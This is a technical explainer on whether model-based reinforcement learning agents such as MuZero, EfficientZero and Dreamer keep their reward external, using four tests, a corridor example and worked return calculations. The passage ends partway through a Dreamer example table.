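# How far MuZero, Dreamer and similar model-based agents keep reward external

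## What does it mean for an agent's reward to be external?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called the reward over time. Whatever the agent acts on is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. A robot learning to walk might receive a reward proportional to its forward motion, and a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. Nobody shows the agent the right action, and a reward may result from an action it took much earlier.

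Model-based agents also learn to predict their surroundings, and they choose actions by looking ahead in those predictions. Unlike simpler agents, they therefore need a way to assign rewards to predicted futures. They may use a rule that a programmer wrote and that training never changes, or a network that they trained on past rewards.

Some proposed designs for larger agents, including Yann LeCun's architecture, depend on a fixed objective that is separate from a trainable world model. Existing model-based agents provide evidence about whether builders can keep the two separate, and what they give up by doing so.

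### Reward, return and value

The rule by which an agent picks an action in each state is its policy. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step adds 1 to the return, and the same reward on the fourth step adds 0.9³, or 0.729. Any γ below 1 keeps the sum finite even in a task that never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9.

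An agent cannot know its return in advance, so most agents learn a value function, which estimates the return from a given state. Because Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, the value of a state should equal the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows, and many learning algorithms adjust the estimate until the two sides roughly agree. A state can yield no reward and still have a high value because it leads to reward later. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among the practical pitfalls for people learning the basic algorithms.

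Papers often use "reward" for the reward function, the reward signal and the reward predictor. For a robot that collects empty cans, the reward function is the rule that defines the task by giving +1 for each can that lands in the bin. The reward signal is the stream of numbers the robot receives during training, mostly zeros with an occasional 1. The robot may also have a reward predictor, a trained network (or one trained output of a larger network) that estimates the reward signal and might output 0.93 as the gripper opens over the bin. Its value function, which estimates future reward, might output 5.2 for a room full of cans before the robot has touched any of them.

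"Critic" is also ambiguous. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that it can mean the source of the reward, which belongs to the environment, or the "adaptive critic", which estimates values inside the agent. So an agent's critic can be external in one paper's terms and internal in another's, even if the two agents are identical. They also think that what the field calls rewards would be better named reward signals, since psychologists use "reward" for an object or event, such as food, and the signal is what the brain produces in response.

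### Looking ahead with a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) divides it into parts. An encoder compresses an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, the model's internal description of the situation as a list of numbers. A memory keeps information from earlier steps. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Many designs add a decoder, which turns a latent state back into a predicted observation.

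If the agent feeds each prediction back in as the start of the next, it can predict a sequence of steps without interacting with the environment. This is called an imagined rollout. Some agents use these rollouts to plan each action, comparing the predicted results of several candidates and taking the best. Others use them to train a policy, which then acts without looking ahead. Either way, each imagined step needs a reward, which the environment can't supply.

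A hand-written reward function can score imagined states if the world model produces what the function takes as input. For example, a function that checks a robot's joint angles is easy to apply to predicted joint angles. It cannot be applied to a latent state unless a decoder or some other output translates that state back, because the meaning of the latent numbers was set during training and the programmer does not know it. Some tasks also have no written reward function. If the reward is a person pressing a button, the agent can record the presses, but it cannot ask the person to judge ten thousand imagined futures. A reward predictor is then the obvious solution.

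### Where the textbook draws the line

The standard textbook treatment always places the computation of reward outside the agent. Under its general rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of the environment, and reward must belong there because it defines the task. If an agent could set its own reward at will, its best policy would simply be to set it high and do nothing else, so the reward would no longer define a task.

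The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, which may not match the edge of a body or a program. A robot's motors and sensors count as part of the environment because the learning algorithm can only send them commands and receive signals back. If a chip inside the robot computes the reward, the reward is still external as long as the learner cannot change the computation. The agent may know how its reward is computed. Even with the full formula, it can face a hard problem, just as a person can understand exactly how a Rubik's cube works and fail to solve it.

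Singh and colleagues extend the point to animals. Every reward signal an animal receives originates within its own body, so they treat the learner as only part of the organism and divide its environment into an external part (the world) and an internal part (the rest of the animal). Evolution hard-wires the reward function, which stays fixed for the learner. Their formal version searches a space of reward functions for the one under which a learning agent achieves the highest expected fitness. A reward function can therefore be external and still change, through a slower process outside the learner's lifetime. A human designer who edits the reward between training runs plays roughly the same role as evolution.

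Sutton (2022) proposes a "common model of the intelligent agent" that lists the goal under the agent's interaction with its world and evaluation among the agent's internal components. This is consistent with the textbook if evaluation means the value function. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) considers a harder case, a step that processes observations before the learning algorithm receives them. The step can be counted as part of the environment or part of the agent, and the two descriptions are equivalent as accounts of what happens. But the optimal value function generally differs between them, because it is a function of different states. A world model's encoder is such a step, so two engineers could agree on all of an agent's code and still disagree about whether the encoder is inside the agent.

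The textbook rule has another gap, the most important one for model-based agents: it covers the reward that the environment sends but not the rewards an agent imagines. The environment is usually described by a single probability distribution, p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the next state s′ and the reward r together for a state s and an action a. A model that imitates the environment completely will therefore imitate its rewards as well. Dyna-Q, a simple teaching example of a model-based agent, does this without a neural network. For each state and action it has tried, it stores the next state and reward it last observed. Its reward is external by the textbook rule, but it plans using these stored rewards.

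### Four tests

It is clearer to drop "inside" and "outside" as general labels and ask about particular connections. Four questions cover most of what people mean when they call a reward external:

- Source: does something outside the trained network compute the reward?
- Decision: does planning or policy training read that outside function?
- Weights: does reward error leave the world model unshaped?
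- Replacement: can a builder swap the reward without retraining?

Nearly all rewards are external in the sense that they come from outside the agent. For example, a game's code keeps the score, or a sensor measures the output of a chemical plant. The exceptions include rewards for encountering things the agent's own model predicts badly, since these rewards change as the model learns.

The weights test matters because of how networks learn. Training measures the error in a network's outputs and uses the gradient, which shows how the error changes with each weight, to adjust the weights and reduce the error. If the reward predictor and the world model share weights, errors about reward also change how the model represents the world. Builders can prevent this by stopping the gradient, so that the predictor reads the latent state without altering it. Whether they should is debatable. Oh wants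 the encoder to capture predictive structure in general, so that the same latent state can serve many tasks, but also lists reward-prediction error among the signals that keep imagined rollouts in line with real experience. A latent state adapted to one reward may be compact and efficient, but it may also have lost details that the next reward depends on.

Oh claims that a world model's benefit is letting an agent take on a new goal or reward function without relearning the environment's dynamics. The dynamics model can be reused, but other parts of the agent may not be reusable, because a value function or policy learned under the old reward still reflects that reward. For example, an agent can compute rewards with a hand-written function at each step it looks ahead and use a learned value function to estimate the rewards after that. If the builder then changes the hand-written function,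 the value function can still bias the agent toward the previous task.

The table sets out how the answers combine for some simple designs.

| Design | Source | Decision | Weights | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written function scores predicted states, look-ahead reaches the end of the task | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, with a learned value function beyond a short look-ahead | Pass | Pass for the steps it looks ahead | Pass | Fail until the value function retrains |
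| Reward predictor with its gradient stopped | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail, though only the parts trained on reward need retraining |
| Reward predictor that shares weights with the world model | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No world model, policy learns from real rewards | Pass | Pass | Does not apply | Fail |

In all five designs in the table, the reward comes from outside the agent, so the source test alone cannot distinguish them. The fourth design passes only that test. MuZero and Dreamer, the best-known agents in this family, both learn to predict reward, so a single answer about whether either agent's reward is external gives a reader little information.

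### A corridor with a lamp

A small example shows how the difference can affect behaviour. A corridor has nine cells. The agent starts in cell 5, and the goal is cell 9, at the right-hand end. Entering the goal earns a reward of 1, every other step earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. In every training run, a green lamp stands at the goal.

Two agents learn to walk this corridor. Assume that both have accurate world models, which correctly predict the cell each step leads to and predict that the lamp will stay where it is. Both agents compare the same two plans, four steps right and four steps left. Agent A scores each predicted state with a written function that returns 1 for cell 9 and 0 for any other cell. Agent B scores it with a reward predictor that learned from the rewards of the training runs and shares weights with the world model. While the lamp stays at the goal, both agents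 give the right-hand plan a return of 0.729 and the left-hand plan 0, so both walk right and an observer could not tell them apart.

If the lamp is moved to cell 1, agent A's figures do not change, because its function does not depend on the lamp. B's behavior depends on what its predictor learned, which the training data do not determine. The lamp was at cell 9 in every training run, so a predictor that responds to the cell, one that responds to the lamp, and any blend of the two would all fit the data perfectly and get the same training scores. If B's predictor learned the cell, B walks right like A. If it learned the lamp, B expects 0.729 on the left and nothing on the right, walks left, and earns 0. If it puts weight w on the lamp and 1 − w on the cell, the left-hand plan scores 0.729w and the right-hand plan 0.729(1 − w), so B walks left whenever w is above one half.

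It would be too quick to conclude that A is safe. A's good result leans on the assumption that its world model tracks the cell correctly after the lamp moves. Suppose the model had instead learned to count cells from the lamp, so that it numbers the lamp's own cell 9 and predicts that each step towards the lamp raises the number by one. That model fits the training runs just as well. With the lamp at the left-hand end, it predicts that four steps left lead to "cell 9", the written function duly returns 1, and A walks left beside B. The written function rules out a mistaken reward predictor. It does nothing about a mistaken state. (Other landmarks would help here. If the corridor also has a door and a window, the model has to predict those too, and counting from the lamp would soon produce errors.)

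B's mistake is also fixable if B keeps learning. When it reaches the lamp, it receives 0 where it had predicted 1, and adjusts its prediction. B tends to discover overestimates this way because its plans lead straight to the missing reward. Underestimates can last much longer. Suppose the builder moves the goal to cell 1 but leaves the lamp at cell 9. The builder edits one number in A's reward function, and A's next plan goes left. B walks right as before, finds no reward at cell 9, and lowers its prediction there. But it has never recorded a reward at the left-hand end, so it now predicts no reward from either plan, and it will discover the new goal only if it happens to reach cell 1 while exploring.

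A's quick switch depends on planning all the way to both ends. If A could plan only two steps ahead, neither plan would reach a goal, and it would need a learned value function to evaluate cells 3 and 7. Under the old task, cell 7 had a value of 0.9 because it was two steps from the reward. Until that estimate changed, A would also keep walking right, even with the correct new reward function in its code.

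An external reward function can also be a bad one. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to take pieces and lose games, and because its builder wrote that rule outside the network, training will never correct it. If the corridor's builder had written "1 at the lamp" by mistake, A would have followed the lamp wherever it went.

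## How does MuZero handle reward?

MuZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, plays board games and Atari video games by searching through futures that its neural network predicts. It grew out of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that searched in much the same way but had the rules of the game built in. Where the two programs differ, it is mostly because MuZero uses a learned prediction instead of a written rule.

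### AlphaZero searches with the rules

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero one neural network with two outputs. For a board position s, the network gives a list of move probabilities p and a value v, which estimates the final result of the game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. AlphaZero learns both outputs by playing against itself. At the end of each game the rules determine the result z, and training then minimizes

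l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here π is the move probabilities that the search produced, θ is the network's weights, and the last term keeps those weights small. The formula has no term for reward prediction because AlphaZero has no reward predictor.

To choose a move, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path down the tree, favouring moves that look good or have had few visits, and adds one new position at the bottom. It then updates the estimates for every move along the path. After many simulations, the search's recommended moves are those with the most visits.

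*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) contrasts MuZero with this search, which uses the rules to determine the position after each move, the legal moves in each position, and when the game ends. If an imagined line reaches checkmate, the search stops there and takes the result from the simulator instead of the network's estimate, v. If the line stops before the game ends, the search uses v.

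AlphaZero therefore only partly passes the decision test, since a written rule scores the finished games its search reaches and a learned estimate scores every other position. Suppose the builder decides that a draw should count as a loss and changes one number in the simulator. Every stalemate the search reaches now scores −1, but the network still values middlegames likely to end in a draw at about 0 until it is retrained, as the value function did in the corridor example.

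### What MuZero learns instead

Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three uses of the rules with a single learned model made of three functions:

- Representation: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)
- Dynamics: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
- Prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero's representation function encodes recent board positions or screen images into a latent state s⁰. The dynamics function predicts a reward and the next latent state. The prediction function does the same job as AlphaZero's network, but from a latent state instead of a real board. In MuZero's notation, u is a reward the environment gave and r is a reward the network predicted.

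MuZero's latent states serve only to support predictions of reward, value and policy. They don't have to resemble the real game or contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

MuZero still gets the legal moves from the environment at the root of the search tree, where the real position is available. It doesn't filter moves deeper in the tree, because the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games. The search also has no test for checkmate, so it can continue past the end of the game, and the value output must then stay the same at every further step. To teach the network this, Schrittwieser and colleagues treat a finished game during training as an absorbing state, one that no further action can leave.

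With these changes, MuZero still matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and slightly exceeded it in Go. The same algorithm also learned 57 Atari games from screen images. Its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which has no world model.

### Inside the tree, every reward is a prediction

MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. At each step down the tree it picks the action with the highest sum of two terms:

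Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average return the search has estimated for the action, P is the probability the policy output gives it, N is its number of visits so far, ΣN is the total number of visits to all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25 at these search sizes. Reward affects the choice of branch through Q, which matters more as visits accumulate and the second term shrinks.

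When a simulation reaches a new latent state at depth l, the search computes a return for each state along the path and passes it back towards the root. This is the backup:

Gᵏ = rᵏ⁺¹ + γrᵏ⁺² + … + γˡ⁻ᵏ⁻¹rˡ + γˡ⁻ᵏvˡ

Every r in the formula comes from the dynamics function, and vˡ comes from the prediction function. A copy of the code for a later version, which ipsec posted as *Pseudocode for MuZero Unplugged*, separates real rewards from predicted ones. A real move calls the environment, which returns a reward that the code adds to a list. A simulated move calls the network, and the search stores the network's reward output in the new node of the tree. The backup adds this stored prediction to the discounted value from lower in the tree, and the search has no access to the environment's reward function.

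Take a path of two imagined steps, with the discount of 0.997 that MuZero uses in Atari. The network predicts a reward of 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, and gives the final state a value of 10. The return from the root is

0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 10 = 0.997 + 9.940 ≈ 10.94

If the network wrongly predicts 0 for the second reward, the same path returns about 0 + 0 + 9.94 = 9.94. An alternative worth 10.5 would then score higher than this path, though it would score lower if the network predicted the reward correctly. The final value can't make up the difference because it covers only rewards after the second step.

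The gap between the correct and mistaken estimates can grow before the selection rule uses them. Atari scores have no fixed range, so MuZero rescales Q to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values found in the tree so far. If those values are 9 and 11, the correct estimate becomes 0.97 and the mistaken one 0.47.

A deeper search can make the estimate worse. Suppose the value output is accurate and gives the state after the first step its true value, 1 + 0.997 × 10, or 10.97. A search that stops there doesn't use the faulty reward prediction, and its estimate is 0 + 0.997 × 10.97, which is the correct 10.94. A search one step deeper replaces the reward of 1 included in that value with the reward output's prediction of 0, and the estimate falls to 9.94. Each extra step of search takes one more reward from the reward output instead of the value output, and both are learned estimates.

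### Where measured rewards come in

Measured rewards reach MuZero through training. The program stores its games, including each observed reward, and draws short sequences from them. Starting from a real observation, it applies the dynamics function to the K = 5 actions that actually followed and compares the outputs at each step with targets from the stored game. The loss is

lₜ(θ) = Σₖ [ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₜᵏ) + lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₜᵏ) + lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₜᵏ) ] + c‖θ‖²

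with k running from 0 to K. The target for the reward output is the measured reward u, and the target for the policy output is π, which comes from how often the search visited each action. The value output's target is an n-step return:

zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₜ₊ₙ + γⁿνₜ₊ₙ

In Atari, n is 10, so the first ten terms are measured rewards and ν is the search's value for the state ten steps later. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes ν as the average discounted return that the search computes at the root. That average comes from backups like the one above, so predicted rewards also enter the value target.

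In a long game, any single value target is mostly the network's own estimate, ν. If a game gave a reward of 1 on every step forever, the return at a discount of 0.997 would be about 333. The first ten rewards would contribute 9.87 of that, about 3%, and the other 97% would come from ν. The target still isn't circular, because the states where ν is evaluated have their own targets, each with ten measured rewards in it, and repeated training carries that information back to earlier states.

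| Where a return or reward appears | Measured or predicted |
|---|---|
| The game responds to a real action | Measured |
| Target for the reward output | Measured |
| Target for the value output, first n steps | Measured |
| Target for the value output, after n steps | Predicted |
| Each step inside the search tree | Predicted |
| Final value at the bottom of a simulation | Predicted |
| Target for the policy output | Visit counts from a search that used only predictions |

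Two experiments suggest that predicted rewards influence MuZero's behaviour largely by shaping the policy during training, before the agent has to make a given decision. Hamrick and colleagues compared versions of MuZero on eight tasks, with 0% set as the score of a randomly initialized policy and 100% as that of the full agent. A version that looked only one step ahead reached a median of 46.7%. Using deep search only to compute training targets raised this to 68.5%, and using it only to pick actions during training raised it to 66.7%. They concluded that planning helps most during learning. Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise found that a fully trained MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy output alone. Both experiments varied the search as a whole, so neither isolates the effect of the reward output.

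MuZero's reward predictor also needs nonzero rewards to learn from. MuZero averaged 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play also scores 0 and human testers averaged 4,753. A reward output trained only on zeros will tend to predict zero, as with agent B in the corridor. This can only partly explain MuZero's score, because agents without a reward predictor have the same trouble finding the first reward. One such agent, R2D2, did reach 2,061.

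### Board games and Atari use different routes

In board games, MuZero treats the result as a reward on the last move, with a discount of 1, and the value target for every position is that result. The value output can carry all of this information, so the reward output is redundant.

The sources conflict on whether MuZero's reward prediction is trained in board games. Schrittwieser and colleagues say in their appendix on training that they omit the reward loss in board games, and their summary of the equations sets it to zero. But in a footnote in the main text, they say they used squared error for "rewards and values" in chess, Go and shogi. The MuZero Unplugged code applies a reward loss at every imagined step, and a comment in it gives mean squared error as the loss for board games. Most likely, the published board-game agents had no reward loss, and the footnote and the code describe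 a general recipe. The code includes settings only for Atari.

Either arrangement can work, provided that the treatment of finished games matches it. Suppose an imagined move wins the game:

- With a trained reward output, the move earns a predicted reward of 1 and the finished game has a value of 0, so the backup gives 1 + 0 = 1. The Unplugged code sets its targets this way.
- Without one, the move earns 0 and the finished game keeps a value of 1, so the backup gives 0 + 1 = 1. This fits the appendix, in which the value output repeats the same answer past the end of the game.

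If an implementation added the untrained reward output to a final value of 0, the total would be 0 + 0, and the search would not count the win.

Atari games pay rewards throughout, and the amounts vary widely from game to game, so there the reward output matters. To keep the targets manageable, MuZero compresses each reward x before training on it:

h(x) = sign(x)(√(|x| + 1) − 1 + 0.001x)

MuZero compresses rewards, so a reward of 100 becomes about 9.15 and a reward of 10,000 becomes about 109. The network represents the result as weights on the whole numbers from −300 to 300, so a target of 3.7 puts weight 0.3 on 3 and 0.7 on 4. When the search needs a reward, the program averages these numbers using the network's predicted weights and then reverses the compression.

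For a reward that the network can predict with certainty, this recovers the original number. For an uncertain one it doesn't. Suppose a step pays either 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the network has learned this perfectly. The average of the compressed rewards is about 4.57, and reversing the compression gives roughly 30, although the expected reward is 50. A written function applied to each possible outcome and then averaged would give 50. So the reward that the search uses can differ from the true expected reward even when training has gone as well as it can. (Atari games contain little true randomness, but a few frames of video don't always settle what happens next. Hamrick and colleagues mention that a player of Ms. Pacman cannot tell exactly when the ghosts will turn from edible to dangerous.)

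### Learning again from old games

Schrittwieser and colleagues also built a version called MuZero Reanalyze, which learns more from each game. It reruns the search on stored positions with the latest network and uses the new results as policy targets in 80% of training updates. The measured rewards do not change. In the Unplugged code, a replayed game has no environment attached, and each step returns the reward recorded when the game was first played.

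Reanalyze also changes the value target, using five measured rewards instead of the original ten and then adding the value output of a recent copy of the network, without a search. Imagined rewards therefore no longer enter the value target directly, though they still determine the new policy targets. With 200 million frames per game, Reanalyze reached a median of 731% of human performance, compared with 431% for LASER, the best agent without a world model at that amount of data.

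In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) reduced the data needed much further with EfficientZero, which learns from about two hours of play per game. They found that MuZero's reward predictions had large errors even with enough data, and that these errors add up as the search goes deeper. Their example is Pong. If the player stands still while the ball approaches, the point is clearly lost, but it is hard to tell from one image on exactly which frame the score will change. A network that predicts each reward separately has to predict that frame correctly.

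The search hardly needs that precision, since moving the reward of 1 from the second step to the first in the worked backup changes the return by only 0.003. EfficientZero therefore predicts the discounted sum of rewards along the imagined path so far, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step, takes in the imagined states in order and outputs this sum. Its targets are sums of measured rewards. Training covers only five steps, so the program resets the LSTM's memory every five steps when the search runs deeper.

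Ye and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of play from a half-trained Pong agent, then trained a single-reward predictor and a value-prefix predictor on the same part of the recording. The single-reward predictor had the lower error on the training data, but the value-prefix predictor had a much smaller error over five steps on held-out data. This suggests that the single-reward predictor had memorized reward timings that it could not predict in general.

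The value prefix also improved EfficientZero's average scores. When single-reward prediction replaced it, the mean score on 26 games fell from 194% of human performance to 148%, and the median fell from 109% to 55%. The effect varied by game. Road Runner dropped from 17,751 to 3,010, while Crazy Climber rose from 83,940 to 106,090. Ye and colleagues suggest that the value prefix matters most where rewards are rare, as in Pong, and less where they are frequent, as in Qbert. Their figures don't fit this well, since Pong fell only from 20.1 to 16.8 and Qbert lost more than half its score. They also report that in longer training the benefit appears mainly early on.

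EfficientZero also differs from MuZero by clipping rewards before learning from them, which limits how large any one reward can be. MuZero's compression is reversible, at least for certain rewards, but clipping loses information, so two events worth different amounts in the game can give the agent the same reward. The reward remains external because a person wrote the clipping rule and training never changes it, but it no longer exactly matches the game's score.

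### Do later variants change the path?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, made the largest change, and it moves the value output further from measured reward. They start from a weakness of n-step targets. The rewards in an old stored game are true, but they followed from the choices of an older and usually worse policy, so they say little about what the current policy would earn. EfficientZero already dealt with this by using fewer measured rewards for older games and adding a fresh search value after them. EfficientZero V2 goes the whole way. For older data, the value target is the average of the returns that the search computes from the starting state:

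V(s₀) = average over simulations of [ r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴv(ŝ_H) ]

Every reward in the value target is a prediction, and H is the depth that each simulation reaches. The value output therefore learns from targets that contain no measured reward. The reward output still trains on the true reward, and the game's score now affects the value of old positions mainly through that output.

Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of these targets, which grows with the errors in the predicted states, rewards and values. They therefore keep measured rewards in the value target early in training and for the newest data. In their comparisons, this mixed target did better than one that always used measured rewards. The complete agent averaged 243% of human performance on the same 26 Atari games, compared with 194% for EfficientZero, but some of that gain comes from a new search method.

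The search method comes from Gumbel MuZero, which samples a limited set of actions at the root and eliminates the weaker ones in rounds. According to Wang and colleagues, this changes which actions the search tries and how it compares them. The returns it compares are still made up of predicted rewards and a predicted value, so reward follows the same path as in MuZero.

Stochastic MuZero handles games with dice or random tiles, such as backgammon and 2048. It splits each imagined step into the agent's action and then a chance outcome. In the DeepMind code that Mononofu (2022) published as *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, the network predicts a reward only after the chance outcome, and the half-step before it has a reward of 0. The search never calls the environment's own reward function, and the backup line is identical to the one in MuZero Unplugged. The backgammon settings differ in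 that their value targets use the complete measured return of the game. Across these variants, value targets range from using only measured rewards to using none, and the search always plans on predictions.

### MuZero on the four tests

MuZero passes the source test. The game's own code computes the score or the result, and no amount of training changes that code.

MuZero fails the decision test, because both the search and the policy that learns from it use predicted rewards and values. In board games the search may use no reward at all, only the value output's estimate of the result. A builder couldn't easily correct this by giving the search a written reward function, because the function would have to score latent states with no agreed meaning. Ye and colleagues froze a trained network and fitted a decoder to redraw the screen from its latent states. For EfficientZero, which has an extra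 loss that pulls each predicted state towards the encoding of the real next observation, the decoder could redraw the basic scene several steps ahead. For the same agent without that loss, which is closer to MuZero, the decoder could redraw the current screen but not predicted ones. The predicted states may still have contained the information in a form the decoder couldn't handle, since Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift between encoded and predicted states. Even so, a written reward function that needed a picture of the screen would have had little usable input.

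MuZero fails the weights test in Atari, where one loss trains all three functions together and errors in reward prediction pass back through the dynamics function into the representation. This doesn't settle whether an agent needs such training to perform well. If the board-game agents had no reward loss, they pass the test when it is read literally, but only because the game's result, which shapes the same weights, is called value rather than reward.

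MuZero also fails the replacement test. To make a draw count as a loss in AlphaZero, a builder could at least change the number that the search used for finished games. MuZero's search contains no such number, and its old preference is spread across the value and policy outputs and possibly the latent states, which could leave out anything the old reward did not depend on. Reanalyze offers a partial remedy. If the stored observations are enough to compute the new reward, a builder can rewrite the recorded rewards and retrain on old games, without playing any new ones at first. However, the old policy generated those games, so they may contain few examples of whatever the new reward favours.

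## How does Dreamer handle reward, from the first version to Dreamer 4?

Dreamer is a family of model-based agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, mostly at Google's AI laboratories and the University of Toronto. Dreamer trains a policy network, the actor, on imagined rollouts. The actor then picks real actions without looking ahead, whereas MuZero searches through imagined futures before each move. In every version of Dreamer, a learned predictor supplies the reward in the imagined rollouts.

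### The first two versions

The world model in *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) has a reward model as one of its basic parts. A representation model encodes camera images and actions into a latent state, a transition model predicts the next latent state, and the reward model predicts the reward from each latent state. Another network reconstructs the camera image from the latent state, but it is used only to help train the other parts, not in imagined rollouts. On 20 simulated control tasks, the agent averaged a score of 823 after 5 million steps, compared with 786 after 100 million steps for D4PG, the best agent without a world model.

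In this version the actor learned from the slope of the reward predictor as well as from its output. Every part of an imagined rollout is a neural network, so the program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the next latent state, and how that would change the predicted reward. Suppose one more unit of force on a joint raises a number in the latent state by 3, and the predicted reward rises by 0.2 for each unit of that number. The gradient of the predicted reward with respect to force is then 0.6, so training moves the actor towards more force. A written reward function could do the same only if it had a useful slope, and a rule that gives 1 for a can in the bin and 0 otherwise is flat almost everywhere.

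In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) switched to Reinforce for training DreamerV2's actor on Atari. Reinforce needs the value of the return but not its gradient. The actor samples actions in imagination, and training makes an action more likely if the return that followed was above the estimate of the critic, Dreamer's value function, and less likely if it was below. Using the return's gradient still worked much better for continuous control, so DreamerV2 kept doing that there, but DreamerV3 uses Reinforce for everything. Since that change, the actor's training rule has not required the reward to come from a neural network. A developer could substitute a hand-written function, provided that the imagined rollout contained the function's inputs.

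### DreamerV3's world model, part by part

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings throughout. The peer-reviewed version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) published as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, keeps the same equations. The world model has six parts:

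- Sequence model: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Encoder: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- Dynamics predictor: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- Reward predictor: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Continue predictor: ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ | hₜ, zₜ)
- Decoder: x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here x is the observation and a is the action. The sequence model carries a memory, h, from step to step, and z describes the current step. Together h and z make up the latent state. While the agent acts in the real environment, the encoder computes z from the observation. An imagined rollout has no observations, so the dynamics predictor estimates z from h alone.

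The reward predictor, continue predictor and decoder all take the same latent state as input. The continue predictor estimates whether the episode goes on, which also affects the return because no reward can follow the end of an episode. If it wrongly predicts that the player survives a fall, the rollout keeps adding rewards that the player would never receive in the real game.

One loss trains all six parts together:

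L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn trains the dynamics predictor to match the encoder's output, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce output that is easier to predict. Reward error is the middle term of L_pred. It has the same nominal weight as the image term, but the reward is a single number, while a Minecraft frame at DreamerV3's resolution of 64 × 64 pixels in three colours contains 12,288. The image therefore probably supplies most of the learning signal, and Hafner and colleagues report that the agent's performance depends mainly on reconstruction. The reward term still trains the encoder and the sequence model as well as the reward predictor.

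The true reward can be simple. In Minecraft, a video game where players gather materials and craft tools, DreamerV3 receives +1 the first time in an episode that it obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. It also loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost and regains 0.01 for each heart restored. Since each item is rewarded only once per episode, the reward depends on what happened earlier in the episode. Hafner and colleagues therefore added each item's highest count so far to the agent's observation.

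DreamerV3's decoder reconstructs the inventory counts along with the image. A programmer could in principle decode the counts at each imagined step and apply the written reward rule to them, which was hardly an option with MuZero's latent states. The computed reward would be only as accurate as the predicted counts. DreamerV3 does not do this, and its rollouts stay in latent form, partly for speed. DreamerV2 could simulate 2,500 rollouts in parallel on one graphics processor because it left out images.

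### Two imagined steps

DreamerV3 starts its rollouts from states in stored experience and imagines 15 steps ahead. To score them it uses the λ-return, which combines predicted rewards with the critic's estimates:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γcₜ₊₁[(1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λGₜ₊₁]

At the last imagined state, G is simply the critic's estimate v. The discount γ is 0.997. With λ at 0, the formula would take one predicted reward and leave the rest to the critic. With λ at 1, it would add up predicted rewards to the end of the rollout. DreamerV3 sets λ to 0.95, so it relies mostly on the reward predictor inside the rollout. (The formula above follows DreamerV2 in using the critic's value for the next state. The published formulas for DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 have vₜ in that place, most likely a slip in the indexing.)

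Suppose that in a two-step rollout, the player opens a crafting table and then makes its first stone pickaxe of the episode, so the true rewards are 0 and 1. The critic correctly values the state after the second step at 3, and therefore the state after the first at 1 + 0.997 × 3 = 3.991. It values the starting state at 3.5 because the actor doesn't always go on to make the pickaxe. The continue predictor outputs 1 throughout.

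| | Reward predicted | Reward missed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward for the pickaxe | 1 | 0 |
| G₁ = r₂ + 0.997 × 3 | 3.991 | 2.991 |
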